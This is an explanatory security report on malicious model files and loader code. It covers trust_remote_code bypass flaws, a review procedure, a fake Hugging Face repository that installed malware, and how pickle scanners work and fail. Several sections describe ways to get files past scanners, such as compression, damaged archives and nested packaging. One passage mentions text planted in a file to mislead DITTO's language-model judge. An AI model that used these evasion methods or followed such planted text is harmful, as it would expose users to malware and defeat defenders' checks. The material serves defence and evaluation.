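Leaving trust_remote_code off also depends on the library respecting it. Four flaws disclosed in 2026 show how this can fail:

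| Flaw | Affected versions | What happened with the flag off or permission refused |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | A malicious configuration file could make the library download and run code |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers 5.2.0 | The loading code for LightGlue, an image-matching model, could override the setting |
| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0 | The code for two model families always turned the flag on |
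| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.16.1, combining two accounts | The library saved a Python file before asking permission, but didn't run it |

The first vulnerability was the most serious because the standard loading call was enough to trigger it, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*. Many organisations rely on the setting it bypassed (Tarre, 2026, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*). The second, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), affected a single model's loading path.

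OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) lists the code for Kimi K2.5, whose architecture K2.7 Code shares, as one of the two parts affected by the vLLM flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4944* (2026) lists the same two files under another number and describes the problem as an incomplete fix for two earlier flaws.

Accounts differ on which versions the last flaw affects. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) gives 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, while OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* gives 4.57.0 to 5.16.1. The safest assumption is that all versions from 4.49.0 to 5.16.1 are affected. A saved file does nothing by itself, but another program could run it later.

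Transformers used to treat local folders as trusted when a user asked for a model's custom text-generation method, so it ran that code from a downloaded model even without the `trust_remote_code` flag. A June 2026 change, recorded in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*, fixed this. Users who rely on the flag should have a Transformers release later than 5.16.1 and vLLM 0.18.0 or later.

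### What a loader has to do

Hugging Face's *Loading models* divides loading into three steps: create the model with random weights, read the trained weights, and put them into the model. For a custom model, the repository's code defines the layers, and Transformers normally does the rest. A complete modelling file can be as simple as this:

```
import torch
from transformers import PreTrainedModel
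from .configuration_tiny import TinyConfig

class TinyModel(PreTrainedModel):
    config_class = TinyConfig

    def __init__(self, config):
        super().__init__(config)
        self.layer = torch.nn.Linear(config.width, config.width)
        self.post_init()

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.layer(x)
```

The code takes a width from the configuration, builds one layer and defines how input passes through it. Real modelling files are much longer, but most of the extra code is more layers and arithmetic. This example doesn't open any files, because Transformers reads the weights. Tokenizer code usually opens files because it has to read a vocabulary, but those files are in the model's own folder.

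The position of a line in the loader code determines when it runs. Python runs lines outside functions when it imports the file, `__init__` when Transformers builds the model, and `forward` each time the model processes input. A harmful call in `forward` wouldn't run during loading, so a reviewer has to read the whole file even if a test load shows no suspicious activity.

### What sockets and subprocesses add

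A socket lets the loader code send data out. Many programs keep access tokens in environment variables, and the code can send a token to a stranger with a single web request.

A socket also lets the loader download and run more code, which the reviewer hasn't seen. Whoever controls the server can change that code at any time, or send harmless code to some visitors and harmful code to others. Pinning the repository's commit doesn't prevent this because the downloaded code isn't in the repository.

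A subprocess can be any program the user is allowed to run, such as a command shell, a package installer or a tool already logged in to a cloud account. It can keep running after Python exits. It can also open its own network connection, so loader code that contains no socket calls may still send data out through a program it starts.

Some models have good reasons for these calls. The details usually show whether the reason is plausible:

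| Call | Ordinary purpose | What fits that purpose | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subprocess | Compile a kernel, a small program for the graphics processor (GPU) | A fixed command that runs a compiler on source files in the repository | A command that the code downloads or decodes first |
| Download | Fetch a weight file that the model card mentions | A readable address on the publisher's site, a fixed version and a checksum | A hidden address, or a download that the code then runs |
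| Socket | Exchange numbers between GPUs that share a large model | Addresses that the serving program supplies | A fixed address on the public internet |

Even when a compiled kernel has a plausible purpose, the reviewer has to read its source files, because it comes with ordinary program code that runs with the same permissions as the rest of the loader. If nobody on the team can read them, it is better to use a kernel from an established package or do without one. Many models also have a slower version of the same calculation in plain PyTorch.

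Downloads of declared files need similar review. PyTorch's load_state_dict_from_url function fetches a weight file and loads it. It can compare the file with part of a SHA-256 value in the filename, but this check is off by default and may use only the first eight characters. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion values, few enough for an attacker to try variants of a file until one matches. The check will therefore catch a damaged download but may not stop a deliberate replacement. The function also leaves weights-only mode off by default, so a fetched pickle file can run code unless the loader turns the mode on or the user forces it for every load.

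### A review procedure

The review starts from a copy of the repository that the user has downloaded but not loaded:

1. Check whether the library already has its own implementation.
2. List everything that can start code, including commands in the README.
3. Follow the imports from each starting point.
4. Search the files for network, process, dynamic-execution and encoded-text calls, and read the code around each match.
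5. Check the packages that the code requires.
6. Load the same commit that was reviewed.

The user should first check whether Transformers has built-in support for the model's architecture, which can make much of the code review unnecessary. The architecture's name is on the model_type line in config.json, and the user can look it up in Hugging Face's list, which includes deepseek_v3, deepseek_v4 and kimi_k25. If the name is there, the user should update Transformers and try loading the model with trust_remote_code off. Turning it on just in case is a mistake, because Transformers will then generally use the repository's code even if the library has its own version. The built-in version has usually been through the library's public review, and the model's publisher can't change it by updating their repository.

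If there is no built-in version, the auto_map entries in config.json show where loading starts. The tokenizer's settings file can also have its own auto_map. If an entry has an account name, a repository name and two hyphens before the filename, it refers to code in another repository, which needs the same review. For PyTorch Hub, loading starts in hubconf.py. The reviewer should then check the README and any setup instructions for scripts the user is meant to run, and add all of them to the review.

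The reviewer finds the other files by following the imports until each one leads to a file they have read or a package they recognise. In the example above, the dot in `from .configuration_tiny` means that the file is in the same repository. Names without a dot normally refer to installed packages. Compiled libraries often have names ending in .so, .dll or .pyd. Nobody can review them by reading, so the user should build them from source or reject them.

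A text search helps to find the lines that matter most:

```
grep -rnwE "socket|requests|urllib|httpx|subprocess|os\.system|eval|exec|base64|ctypes" \
  --include="*.py" .
```

The first four terms concern the network, and the next two are for starting programs. `eval` and `exec` run text as code, `base64` is a common way to encode data as text, and `ctypes` lets Python call compiled libraries. Harmless matches are common. For example, `model.eval()` in PyTorch only switches a model from training to normal use.

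The search can also miss dangerous code. Python programs can assemble a function's name while they run, so a text search may not find it, and this command searches only .py files, which leaves out shell scripts and Windows batch files. Long strings of random-looking characters, or code that seems deliberately unreadable, are reasons to stop, because publishers rarely have a good reason to obscure the layers of a model they are giving away. For important machines, somebody should read every file that can run. Kimi K2.7 Code has 208 kB of Python, or roughly 5,000 lines, which an experienced programmer could read in a day or two.

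Copies and conversions often take much less time to review. If the Python files in a fork have the same checksums as the original publisher's, the fork has added no Python code. If any differ, a tool such as diff shows the changed lines. A new network call would stand out in a fork that claims only to improve the model's speed.

The code's dependencies can be harder to judge than the code itself. A repository may list them in requirements.txt or in a variable in hubconf.py. The source code in Hugging Face's *dynamic_module_utils* shows that if a package is missing, Transformers stops with an error message containing instructions to install it with pip. The user should look up the package before installing it, because an attacker can publish a harmful package and import it from a harmless-looking modelling file. Some packages run code during installation, before the model loads.

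The last step is to pin the reviewed commit. In Transformers, the user gives that commit's hash, and a separate hash for any code from a second repository. The loading function in vLLM's *dynamic_module* has the same two settings. PyTorch Hub's documentation describes loading a branch or tag, either of which can later point to different code. Users can instead clone the repository with Git, check out the reviewed commit and pass the folder's path to torch.hub.load.

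### How common custom code is

Siddiq and colleagues looked for custom code on five platforms that share models:

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

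On the three large platforms, the researchers counted repositories that had the custom_code tag or contained a file with a typical loader name, such as hubconf.py or a name beginning with modeling_. The counts may therefore include repositories that don't need this code. They may also include copies of the same repository on different platforms. In August 2024, 3,863 repositories with custom code appeared on OpenCSG, which the researchers attribute to a new feature for copying repositories from other sites in bulk.

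Only 1.74% of Hugging Face repositories contain custom code, but the number of new ones that do rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Of all the repositories with custom code, 64.4% were for text generation, so someone who downloads new language models is likely to find loader code in more than 1.74% of them.

The researchers then traced which files could run during loading. They started from the usual entry points and followed function calls and imports, as a human reviewer would. Of 128,487 Python files on all the platforms, 67,009 (52%) were reachable. They ran four tools on these files. Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL look for insecure programming patterns, while YARA looks for text and byte patterns, including ones typical of malware. The results for Hugging Face were:

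| Tool | Repositories with alerts | Most frequent alert | Share of the tool's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | Use of an assert statement | 78.16% |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | Use of NumPy in PyTorch code | 42.29% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Possible timing attack against a secret | 98.48% |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | File format for 3D visualisation | 82.54% |

Most of these alerts have little to do with malice. An assert statement stops a program if a condition is false, and model code uses it for checks such as whether a layer's width divides evenly. Bandit flags assert statements because Python can be set to skip them. Alerts about using NumPy in PyTorch code mainly concern speed and compatibility.

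The timing alert flags code that compares secrets in a way that lets an attacker learn them from small differences in response time. CodeQL raised it 34,132 times on Hugging Face, which seems implausibly high for files that mostly define neural networks. Part of the explanation may be the word "token", which usually means a secret in security software but a piece of text in a language model. Bandit's password rule treats variables with "token" in their names as possible passwords, which probably accounts for many of its 10,097 alerts for hard-coded passwords.

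The YARA rule that matched most often, 24,778 times, detects 3D drawing files, not harmful actions. Model repositories are unlikely to contain that many 3D drawings, so the rule probably matched ordinary data. Another 2,520 matches came from two rules that detect references to virtual machines. Malware often checks for virtual machines to avoid analysis, but some legitimate software checks for them too. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the YARA results are not clear evidence of embedded malware.

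The tools also flag very different shares of repositories. On OpenCSG, Bandit flagged 31.92% and CodeQL 0.50%. The researchers cite an earlier finding that 90.79% of Bandit's alerts are correct, but a correct alert shows only that the code contains an insecure pattern, not that anyone put it there to cause harm.

The rarer alerts are more useful to a reviewer. Semgrep found 494 uses of eval on Hugging Face, and each is worth checking because eval can run text as code. Bandit's most frequent high-severity alert there concerned web templates and occurred only 56 times across 36,697 repositories, so high-severity alerts for starting a program through a shell can't have been more common than that. On PyTorch Hub, possible command injection was Bandit's largest category, with 42 alerts in only 26 repositories. These figures don't cover every subprocess, because Bandit gives some ways of starting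 a program a lower severity, but they suggest that a shell command in a Hugging Face model's loader code is unusual enough to need an explanation.

Siddiq and colleagues also ran several scanners that check uploaded models, including two that Hugging Face uses. The scanners reported nothing in the code that runs during loading, but they mainly inspect saved model files and don't analyse the surrounding Python. A clean result from them is therefore weak evidence that loader code is safe.

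The study traces calls from the usual entry points, so it misses scripts that users start by hand. That makes sense for a study of what the flags permit, but it would have excluded the file that caused the damage in the best-known case of 2026.

### The fake privacy filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. A fake version, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, was online by early May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the main change to the copied model card was an instruction to clone the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS. The page presented these scripts as a way to install the model's dependencies and start it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

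The script loader.py began with decoy code that defined a dummy model, created artificial data and printed fake training messages. It then called a function named `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which had nothing to do with checksums. The function turned off website certificate checks, decoded a hidden web address and fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. It ran the command through PowerShell in an invisible window and suppressed any errors, so this step failed silently on Linux and macOS.

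On Windows, the command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore certain files, and installed a data-stealing program. This program collected browser passwords and login cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. Stolen cookies can let an attacker into an account without the password or a second login code.

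HiddenLayer identified the repository on 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it. HiddenLayer considers the repository's roughly 244,000 downloads and 667 likes "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. The download count therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people ran the script, and HiddenLayer gives no figure for infected computers.

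Several steps of a review would have exposed the attack, but two common precautions would not:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Check the account name | Open-OSS is not OpenAI's account |
| Compare the README with OpenAI's | Shows the added instruction to run a script |
| Leave trust_remote_code off | No protection, because the user starts the script |
| Search for encoded text | Finds the hidden web address |
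| Search for network calls | Finds the download from the text-sharing site |
| Search for process calls | Finds the command passed to PowerShell |
| Pin the commit | No protection, because the command is stored elsewhere |

The search for process calls gives the clearest evidence, because a function that is supposed to verify checksums has no reason to start PowerShell, least of all with a command from the internet. A reviewer could have recognized this without decoding the address or knowing what the downloaded program did. However, the reviewer would have had to include loader.py in the search, and that file appeared in the README's instructions but not necessarily in the configuration.

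Storing the command on another site also let the attacker change the attack without touching the repository. HiddenLayer found six more repositories, from a different account called anthfu, with a nearly identical script that used the same web address. They had been online since 24 April and had names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their copies of loader.py had a different checksum from the one in the fake privacy filter, so a search for that exact file would have missed them. Searching for the shared address, encoded if necessary, could have found them.

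## How model scanners work and how often they err

Someone who downloads models every day can't practically read every file by hand. A scanner automates part of this work, usually without loading the model. Most scanners focus on pickle files.

A scanner can flag a harmless file (a false positive), pass a malicious one (a false negative) or fail to read a file at all. Its coverage is the share of files it can read. Published error rates often leave out unread files, so a scanner can have a published error rate of zero even if it can't read the files that most need checking.

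### Matching imported names against lists

PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all start from the names that a pickle file imports. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the scanner lists the file's instructions with pickletools, collects every function or class that the file would import, and then looks up each name.

ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, mainly uses a denylist of dangerous names. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and flags any name not on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft, uses both kinds of list and can also flag names on neither.

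Checking a file's function names against a list is quick, but a name doesn't show how the file uses the function. JFrog (2025) gives the example of getattr, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Models in the YOLO family use it to fetch "forward", the method that runs the network. An attacker could use it to fetch a function that runs operating-system commands. A scanner that checks only the name has to treat both files the same way. The lists also have gaps. JFrog found a model that existing scanners had marked safe, although loading it would download and load a second, malicious model.

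### Watching the file load

ModelTracer, which Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli described in 2024, loads the pickle file and then analyses a record of what ran. This gives direct evidence of the file's behaviour, however the attacker disguised it. But any malicious code has already run by the time the tool reports a result, so it needs to be used in a sandbox that contains nothing worth stealing. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because it isn't safe to use on an ordinary computer.

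A test load also covers only one run on one machine, so it can miss code that checks for a virtual machine or waits for a later date or input.

### Counting instructions

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) describes a tool that ignores the names and instead counts how often each pickle instruction occurs, then divides each count by the total number of instructions. In the small OrderedDict file shown earlier, each of the seven listed instructions occurs once, so each has a share of 1/7, or 14.3%, leaving aside the header and bookkeeping. A classifier trained on labelled files then uses these shares to classify the file as malicious or harmless.

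The classifier doesn't need a list that is updated whenever attackers find another dangerous function. However, replacing OrderedDict with the name of a function that runs commands wouldn't change any of the proportions it measures, so it depends on malicious files being put together differently from ordinary models. Ohayon and colleagues leave files with deliberately altered proportions for future work. Because the verdict is based on proportions, it also doesn't point the reviewer to a particular function call to investigate.

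### Emulating the pickle machine

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, works out what each call would do without making it:

1. The normal loading function, such as torch.load, opens the file. DITTO intercepts the pickle instructions just before Python would execute them.
2. DITTO carries out the routine instructions itself. For each sensitive import, call or change, it creates a placeholder that records what would have happened.
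3. It discards the steps that have no connection to anything sensitive.
4. A language model reads what remains and judges whether it fits the normal rebuilding of a model.

For one malicious file, this reduced 258 steps to two: importing Python's eval function and calling it to run a string of code. For a YOLO11 model, the record showed that getattr fetched the "forward" method and that nothing afterwards accessed files, the network or other programs, so DITTO passed it.

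DITTO chooses the loading function by the file's extension unless the user specifies one, and a wrong choice can make it miss pickle data. It doesn't send the language model any steps that involve only names on PyTorch's weights-only allowlist. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this with an instruction to ignore warnings, and DITTO still detected the attack, but they describe the test as preliminary.

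DITTO, SafePickle and the name-matching scanners don't examine the code behind an imported name. If a pickle file uses a class from the repository's own Python files, somebody still has to review that class.

### What Hugging Face's labels mean

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists the company's own malware, pickle and secrets scans, along with outside scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), which collects results from many antivirus engines, announced in October 2025 that its results would also appear on the hub's file pages.

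| Scanner | What it checks on the hub |
|---|---|
| ClamAV | Every file, after each commit, for known malware |
| PickleScan | The names that pickle files import |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Files in public repositories, including pickle and Keras models |
| JFrog | Model files, with an analysis of any code found in them |
| VirusTotal | Files, with a link to its public report |

According to Hugging Face's page on pickle, ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits, but Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, says it now detects them in common model files. In a test by Ohayon and colleagues, ClamAV 1.5.1 flagged 3.8% of 79 malicious pickles, though the result may depend on which malware signatures they had installed. VirusTotal flagged 7.7%, but the researchers looked up each file's hash instead of uploading the file, so VirusTotal could recognise only files it had already scanned.

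Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes two badges for the malware scan, "ok" and "infected". A file with neither may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't mean the file passed. The hub also lists the imports in pickle files and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis and warns that this scan is "not 100% foolproof".

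Pickle files can also have the label "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". Hugging Face's pages on malware and pickle scanning don't define "caution", but it probably means that the file imports something on neither list. Qin and colleagues counted the labels on 8,859 files from recent, popular repositories:

| Label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

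They read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Popular repositories are probably safer than average, but false positives are common outside them too. JFrog reports that more than 96% of the models flagged as unsafe by pickle scanning on Hugging Face were false positives. The company sells a competing scanner and has an interest in a high figure, but Qin's result is consistent with it. In a forum thread titled *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a publisher asks how to contest an "unsafe" warning on a model that rates software vulnerabilities.

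If a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face shows users a warning and advises the owner to remove the file. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the company usually leaves flagged models online, and users can still download them at their own risk.

People who download from the command line may never see the message. A reply in the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results* points to the hub client's expand option, which fetches the scan results with the file list:

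```
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

files = HfApi().list_repo_tree(
    "owner/model", revision="COMMIT_HASH", recursive=True, expand=True)
for f in files:
    print(f.path, getattr(f, "security", None))
```

An organisation can use the labels to decide which models to reject. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives a policy that rejects any Hugging Face model whose scan is incomplete or has a result other than "safe". Treating a missing result as a failure is sensible, but the policy would have rejected 34% of the files that Qin and colleagues counted (3,019 of 8,859) if applied to each file.

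Some warnings concern files that the user doesn't need. When the security company Mend.io chooses which flagged models to investigate, it ignores warnings about training_args.bin, a file used only for fine-tuning, according to its page *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*.

### DITTO's comparison

Qin and colleagues first tested the three name-matching scanners on 706 harmless pickle files from Hugging Face. PickleScan flagged 177 (25.1%). The sample included the 21 files with an "unsafe" label, which PickleScan was almost certain to flag because the hub uses it too. The other 685 had no valid scan result on the hub, and PickleScan flagged 156 (22.8%). Neither group is a random sample, so the rate for all pickle files on the hub could be quite different.

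The full comparison used PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below count only the files that each scanner could read:

| Scanner | Files read, of 1,051 | False positives | False negatives | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
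| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

PickleScan's 0% miss rate excludes seven malicious files with unusual packaging that none of the three older scanners could read. ModelScan passed seven malicious files that it did read.

DITTO did best by a wide margin, but Qin and colleagues built both the tool and the benchmark. They created nine of the 92 malicious files to demonstrate weaknesses in existing scanners, and they designed DITTO with those weaknesses in mind. The other 83 came from the PickleBall collection, where earlier scanners had already found nearly all of the malicious files, so the test includes few attacks that no scanner has ever caught. DITTO found all 92, but even if the files had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. To their credit, Qin and colleagues read the 706 files by hand, corrected a wrong label in the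 older collection and published their code.

DITTO's error rate also depends on the language model it uses. With the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it averaged seven false positives over three runs. With GPT-4.1-nano, it produced three false positives but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The missed files were demonstrations that ran a command only to print a message, and the model apparently classified them as harmless. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors. Anyone who changes the language model would need to repeat the test before relying on the published error rates.

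Qin and colleagues examined all 20 false positives from the three default runs. In seven, the language model's explanation described harmless behaviour, but its verdict was "likely malicious". In the other 13, the record didn't contain enough information to rule out an attack. A reviewer can catch the contradictory verdicts by reading the explanations.

### SafePickle's results

Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, trained their classifiers on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones. These rates are consistent with two misses among 16 malicious files and four false positives among 130 harmless ones. With so few malicious files, one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by about six points.

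They summarise the result as an F1 score of 90.01%, against 62.75% for Fickling, the best of the existing scanners. F1 combines both kinds of error:

```
F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false positives + missed)
   = 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 4 + 2)
   = 82.4%
```

The published 90.01% averages this score with the equivalent score for harmless files, 97.7%. The other scanners' scores appear to count only malicious files, so the fairer comparison is about 82% against 63%. SafePickle is still ahead, but by less than the paper suggests.

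A harder test ran SafePickle's classifier on the PickleBall collection, which it hadn't seen in training. It caught 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones, wrongly flagging about 100 of 255. PickleScan did better, catching 97.2% of the malicious files and passing 92.6% of the harmless ones. The paper reports an F1 score of 81.22% for SafePickle on this test, but the detection rates in the same paper imply about 59%, or 67% when averaged over both classes. When the same type of classifier was trained on the PickleBall files, it passed 96.2% of the harmless ones. A user would probably have to retrain it on the kinds of models they download.

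PickleScan's results varied even more. It passed 92.6% of the harmless PickleBall files but none of the 648 in SafePickle's collection. The difference suggests that SafePickle's collection contains an unusual number of files with suspicious imports, and is a good reason not to treat any scanner's false-positive rate as fixed.

In another test, SafePickle caught all nine disguised files, most of which got past the existing scanners. Ohayon and colleagues published their data but not their proprietary code, so outsiders can rebuild the method but can't check the original program.

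### What an alarm means when malicious files are rare

Suppose that an organisation scans 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious, and that the scanner catches all 10. The number of false alarms then depends on the 9,990 harmless files:

| | False-positive rate of 25.1% | False-positive rate of 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2,507 | 70 |
| Real alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.4% | 12.5% |
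| Review time at 10 minutes per alarm | 420 hours | 13 hours |

At the higher rate, a reviewer would spend more than ten working weeks on the alarms and find one malicious file in about 250. Few people would keep reading them carefully. JFrog describes this problem with TensorFlow models. Scanners had marked more than 28,000 of these models as suspicious, many only because they contained a component that can hold Python code. Users learned to ignore the label, even on a demonstration model that did run a command.

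At the lower rate, the work takes less than two days. One alarm in eight is real, so each is worth investigating, but a reviewer who accused the publisher after every alarm would usually be wrong.

The same figures apply to someone checking a single model. Before the scan, the chance that the file is malicious is 0.1%. An alarm raises that chance to 0.4% at the higher false-alarm rate and to 12.5% at the lower one. If only one file in 10,000 were malicious, even the more precise scanner would give 70 false alarms for every real one.

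With ModelScan's error rates on PickleBench, the organisation would have about 490 false alarms but would miss roughly one of the 10 malicious files. It would have no result for files that the scanner couldn't read.

### Allowlists or denylists

Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues for allowlists because a complete denylist would have to include every dangerous function in virtually every Python library, which nobody can achieve. As a test, the company uploaded a malicious file with a dangerous import to Hugging Face, and the site's scanners didn't flag it. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs who similarly calls denylists "not scalable or adaptable".

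An allowlist can be short because most popular models import the same few names. Trail of Bits built one from 3,000 pickle files in top Hugging Face repositories. It includes only imports that can't run code, read or change parts of objects, import anything else or start another round of unpickling. In the company's own test, the list blocked every malicious file and let through 99% of the clean ones. The clean files came from public repositories similar to those used to build the list, and the malicious files were clean files with an attack added. The test therefore doesn't show how the list handles unusual models.

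Qin and colleagues' 99.5% false-positive rate for Fickling seems to contradict this, but they tested its default list, which permits only a few built-in names such as set and bool. The machine-learning list appears to be separate. Fickling users should check which list is active.

An allowlist makes extra work for people with uncommon models. YOLO files, for example, need getattr, which can't meet Trail of Bits' conditions because it reads parts of objects. Someone has to either examine each such model or add getattr to the list, which would also allow it in malicious files.

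A denylist doesn't need an update when a new library appears, and it causes fewer interruptions. Its alarms name functions that somebody has already identified as dangerous, which gives the reviewer a place to start. However, it misses attacks that use an unlisted function. That may be tolerable on a hub, where the label is only advice and false alarms affect millions of files. A company that loads a few families of models on machines with credentials has more reason to choose an allowlist, because it can review the missing names once and then enforce the list. Fickling can enforce an allowlist as well as scan files. One line at the start of a Python program makes it check every import during unpickling and stop with an error at the first name that isn't on the list.

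## Why compressed or disguised files pass scanners

A scanner has to find the pickle instructions in a file before it can check them, and it uses different code from the loader to do so. If the two read the file differently, the loader can run instructions that the scanner never examined. According to JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), PickleScan works only if it interprets files precisely as PyTorch would.

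Scanning is hard because loaders accept so many kinds of file. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for this variety in *The Art of Hide and Seek*: libraries pack weights into archives with configuration files, compress large models to save space, and still read old formats for compatibility. A scanner's developers have to reproduce all of this file handling, and an attacker can exploit any case they miss.

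The known differences fall into six classes:

| Difference | What the scanner does | What the loader does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression or archive type | Doesn't unpack the format | Unpacks it and runs the pickle inside | Unpack as the loader does, within limits |
| Misleading extension | Chooses its method by the filename | Looks at the contents | Identify files by content |
| Damaged archive | Stops at the damage | Ignores the damage | Scan what is readable, but fail the file |
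| Several pickles in one file | Treats one of them as plain data | Runs each of them | Scan every pickle that the loader would run |
| Scanner error | Stops before it reports the harmful part | Runs the harmful part | Treat errors as failures |
| Unlisted function | Looks for names on a denylist | Calls a function that isn't on it | Use an allowlist and rescan after updates |

All six depend only on the model file, unlike ShadowPickle, which also needs an altered Python installation. They also differ from programs appended to GGUF files, because the loader never reads those programs.

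### The nullifAI models

In January 2025, ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about two models that contained malicious code but had no "unsafe" label. The company published its findings in February and named the evasion technique nullifAI. Both models were PyTorch checkpoints packed as 7z archives instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why PickleScan missed them.

The 7z format also prevented torch.load from opening the files. A victim would have had to extract the pickle and load it separately, so the disguise made the attack harder to detect but also less likely to work.

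The pickle inside was also broken. Its first instructions opened a reverse shell to a fixed internet address, using a method suited to the victim's operating system, and the data became invalid shortly afterwards. Python runs pickle instructions as it reads them, so the shell would have opened before the load failed. But PickleScan first checked whether the file was valid, and looked for dangerous functions only if it was.

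ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files, identical except for an extra byte in the second that made it invalid just before its end. PickleScan warned about the dangerous function in the first file but reported only an error for the second. Loading either file in Python created a small text file.

The researchers thought the models looked "more like a proof-of-concept model for testing a novel attack method." The details support this view, since neither repository imitated a well-known model, one had a name made up entirely of zeros, and the standard loading function couldn't open either checkpoint. But the reverse shells were real, and anyone who unpacked and loaded the files would have run them. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to look for threats in broken pickle files.

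### PickleCloak's 22 loading paths

In August 2025, Liu and colleagues published a systematic search for such gaps, done with a tool called PickleCloak. They traced every route from the public loading functions of common machine-learning libraries to Python's pickle module. Five libraries had at least one such route: NumPy, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras, NVIDIA's NeMo and Joblib, a general library for saving Python objects. The researchers then read the code by hand and built a test file for each route. They counted 22 loading paths, which differ in the layers of packaging around the pickle.

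The tests used PickleScan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5 and the online scanners of Hugging Face and Protect AI. Each file called a well-known function for running commands, to make it as easy to detect as possible. If a scanner missed a file, it had probably never reached the pickle.

| Packaging around the pickle | Loading paths | Missed by all four scanners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One archive | 2 | 1 |
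| One layer of compression | 6 | 6 |
| A compressed archive | 1 | 1 |
| A compressed file inside an archive | 6 | 6 |
| An archive inside an archive | 4 | 3 |
| A compressed archive with another archive inside | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 19 |

Protect AI's scanner did best, but it handled only three of the 22 paths, and one of those incompletely. Even among ordinary ZIP archives, ModelScan and Hugging Face's scanner could find a pickle in a PyTorch file but missed one in a Keras file.

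Many of the missed files can be made without any trickery. Joblib has a documented option for compressing the files it saves, with six methods to choose from, and none of the scanners could read the results. Even an honest publisher who compresses a model to save disk space produces a file that these scanners can't check. PyTorch no longer offers a way to save checkpoints as TAR archives, an older format, but its loader still accepts them, so a scanner that handles only the formats PyTorch writes today will miss files that PyTorch can load.

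A NeMo model is a TAR archive that can contain a Joblib file compressed in any of the six ways, so this nesting alone accounts for six of the 22 paths.

### Files that make the scanner fail

Liu and colleagues also looked for ways to stop a scan before it produced a result. They found the places where PickleScan, ModelScan or Python's ZIP library stops with an error, then tested whether a file could trigger the error and still load in the machine-learning library. This worked for nine errors. Seven of the nine test files got past all four scanners, and at least one scanner detected each of the other two.

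Six of the errors came from Python's ZIP library, which scanners use to open archives. PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, which tolerates inconsistencies that Python's library rejects. Similar flaws were already public in March 2025. In one, described by GitLab, the filename in a ZIP header differed from the name in the archive's directory, which made PickleScan stop with an error, but PyTorch still loaded the model. Altering certain flag bits in the headers had the same effect, according to GitLab's *GHSA-2fh4-gpch-vqv4* (2025). PickleScan 0.0.23 fixed both flaws.

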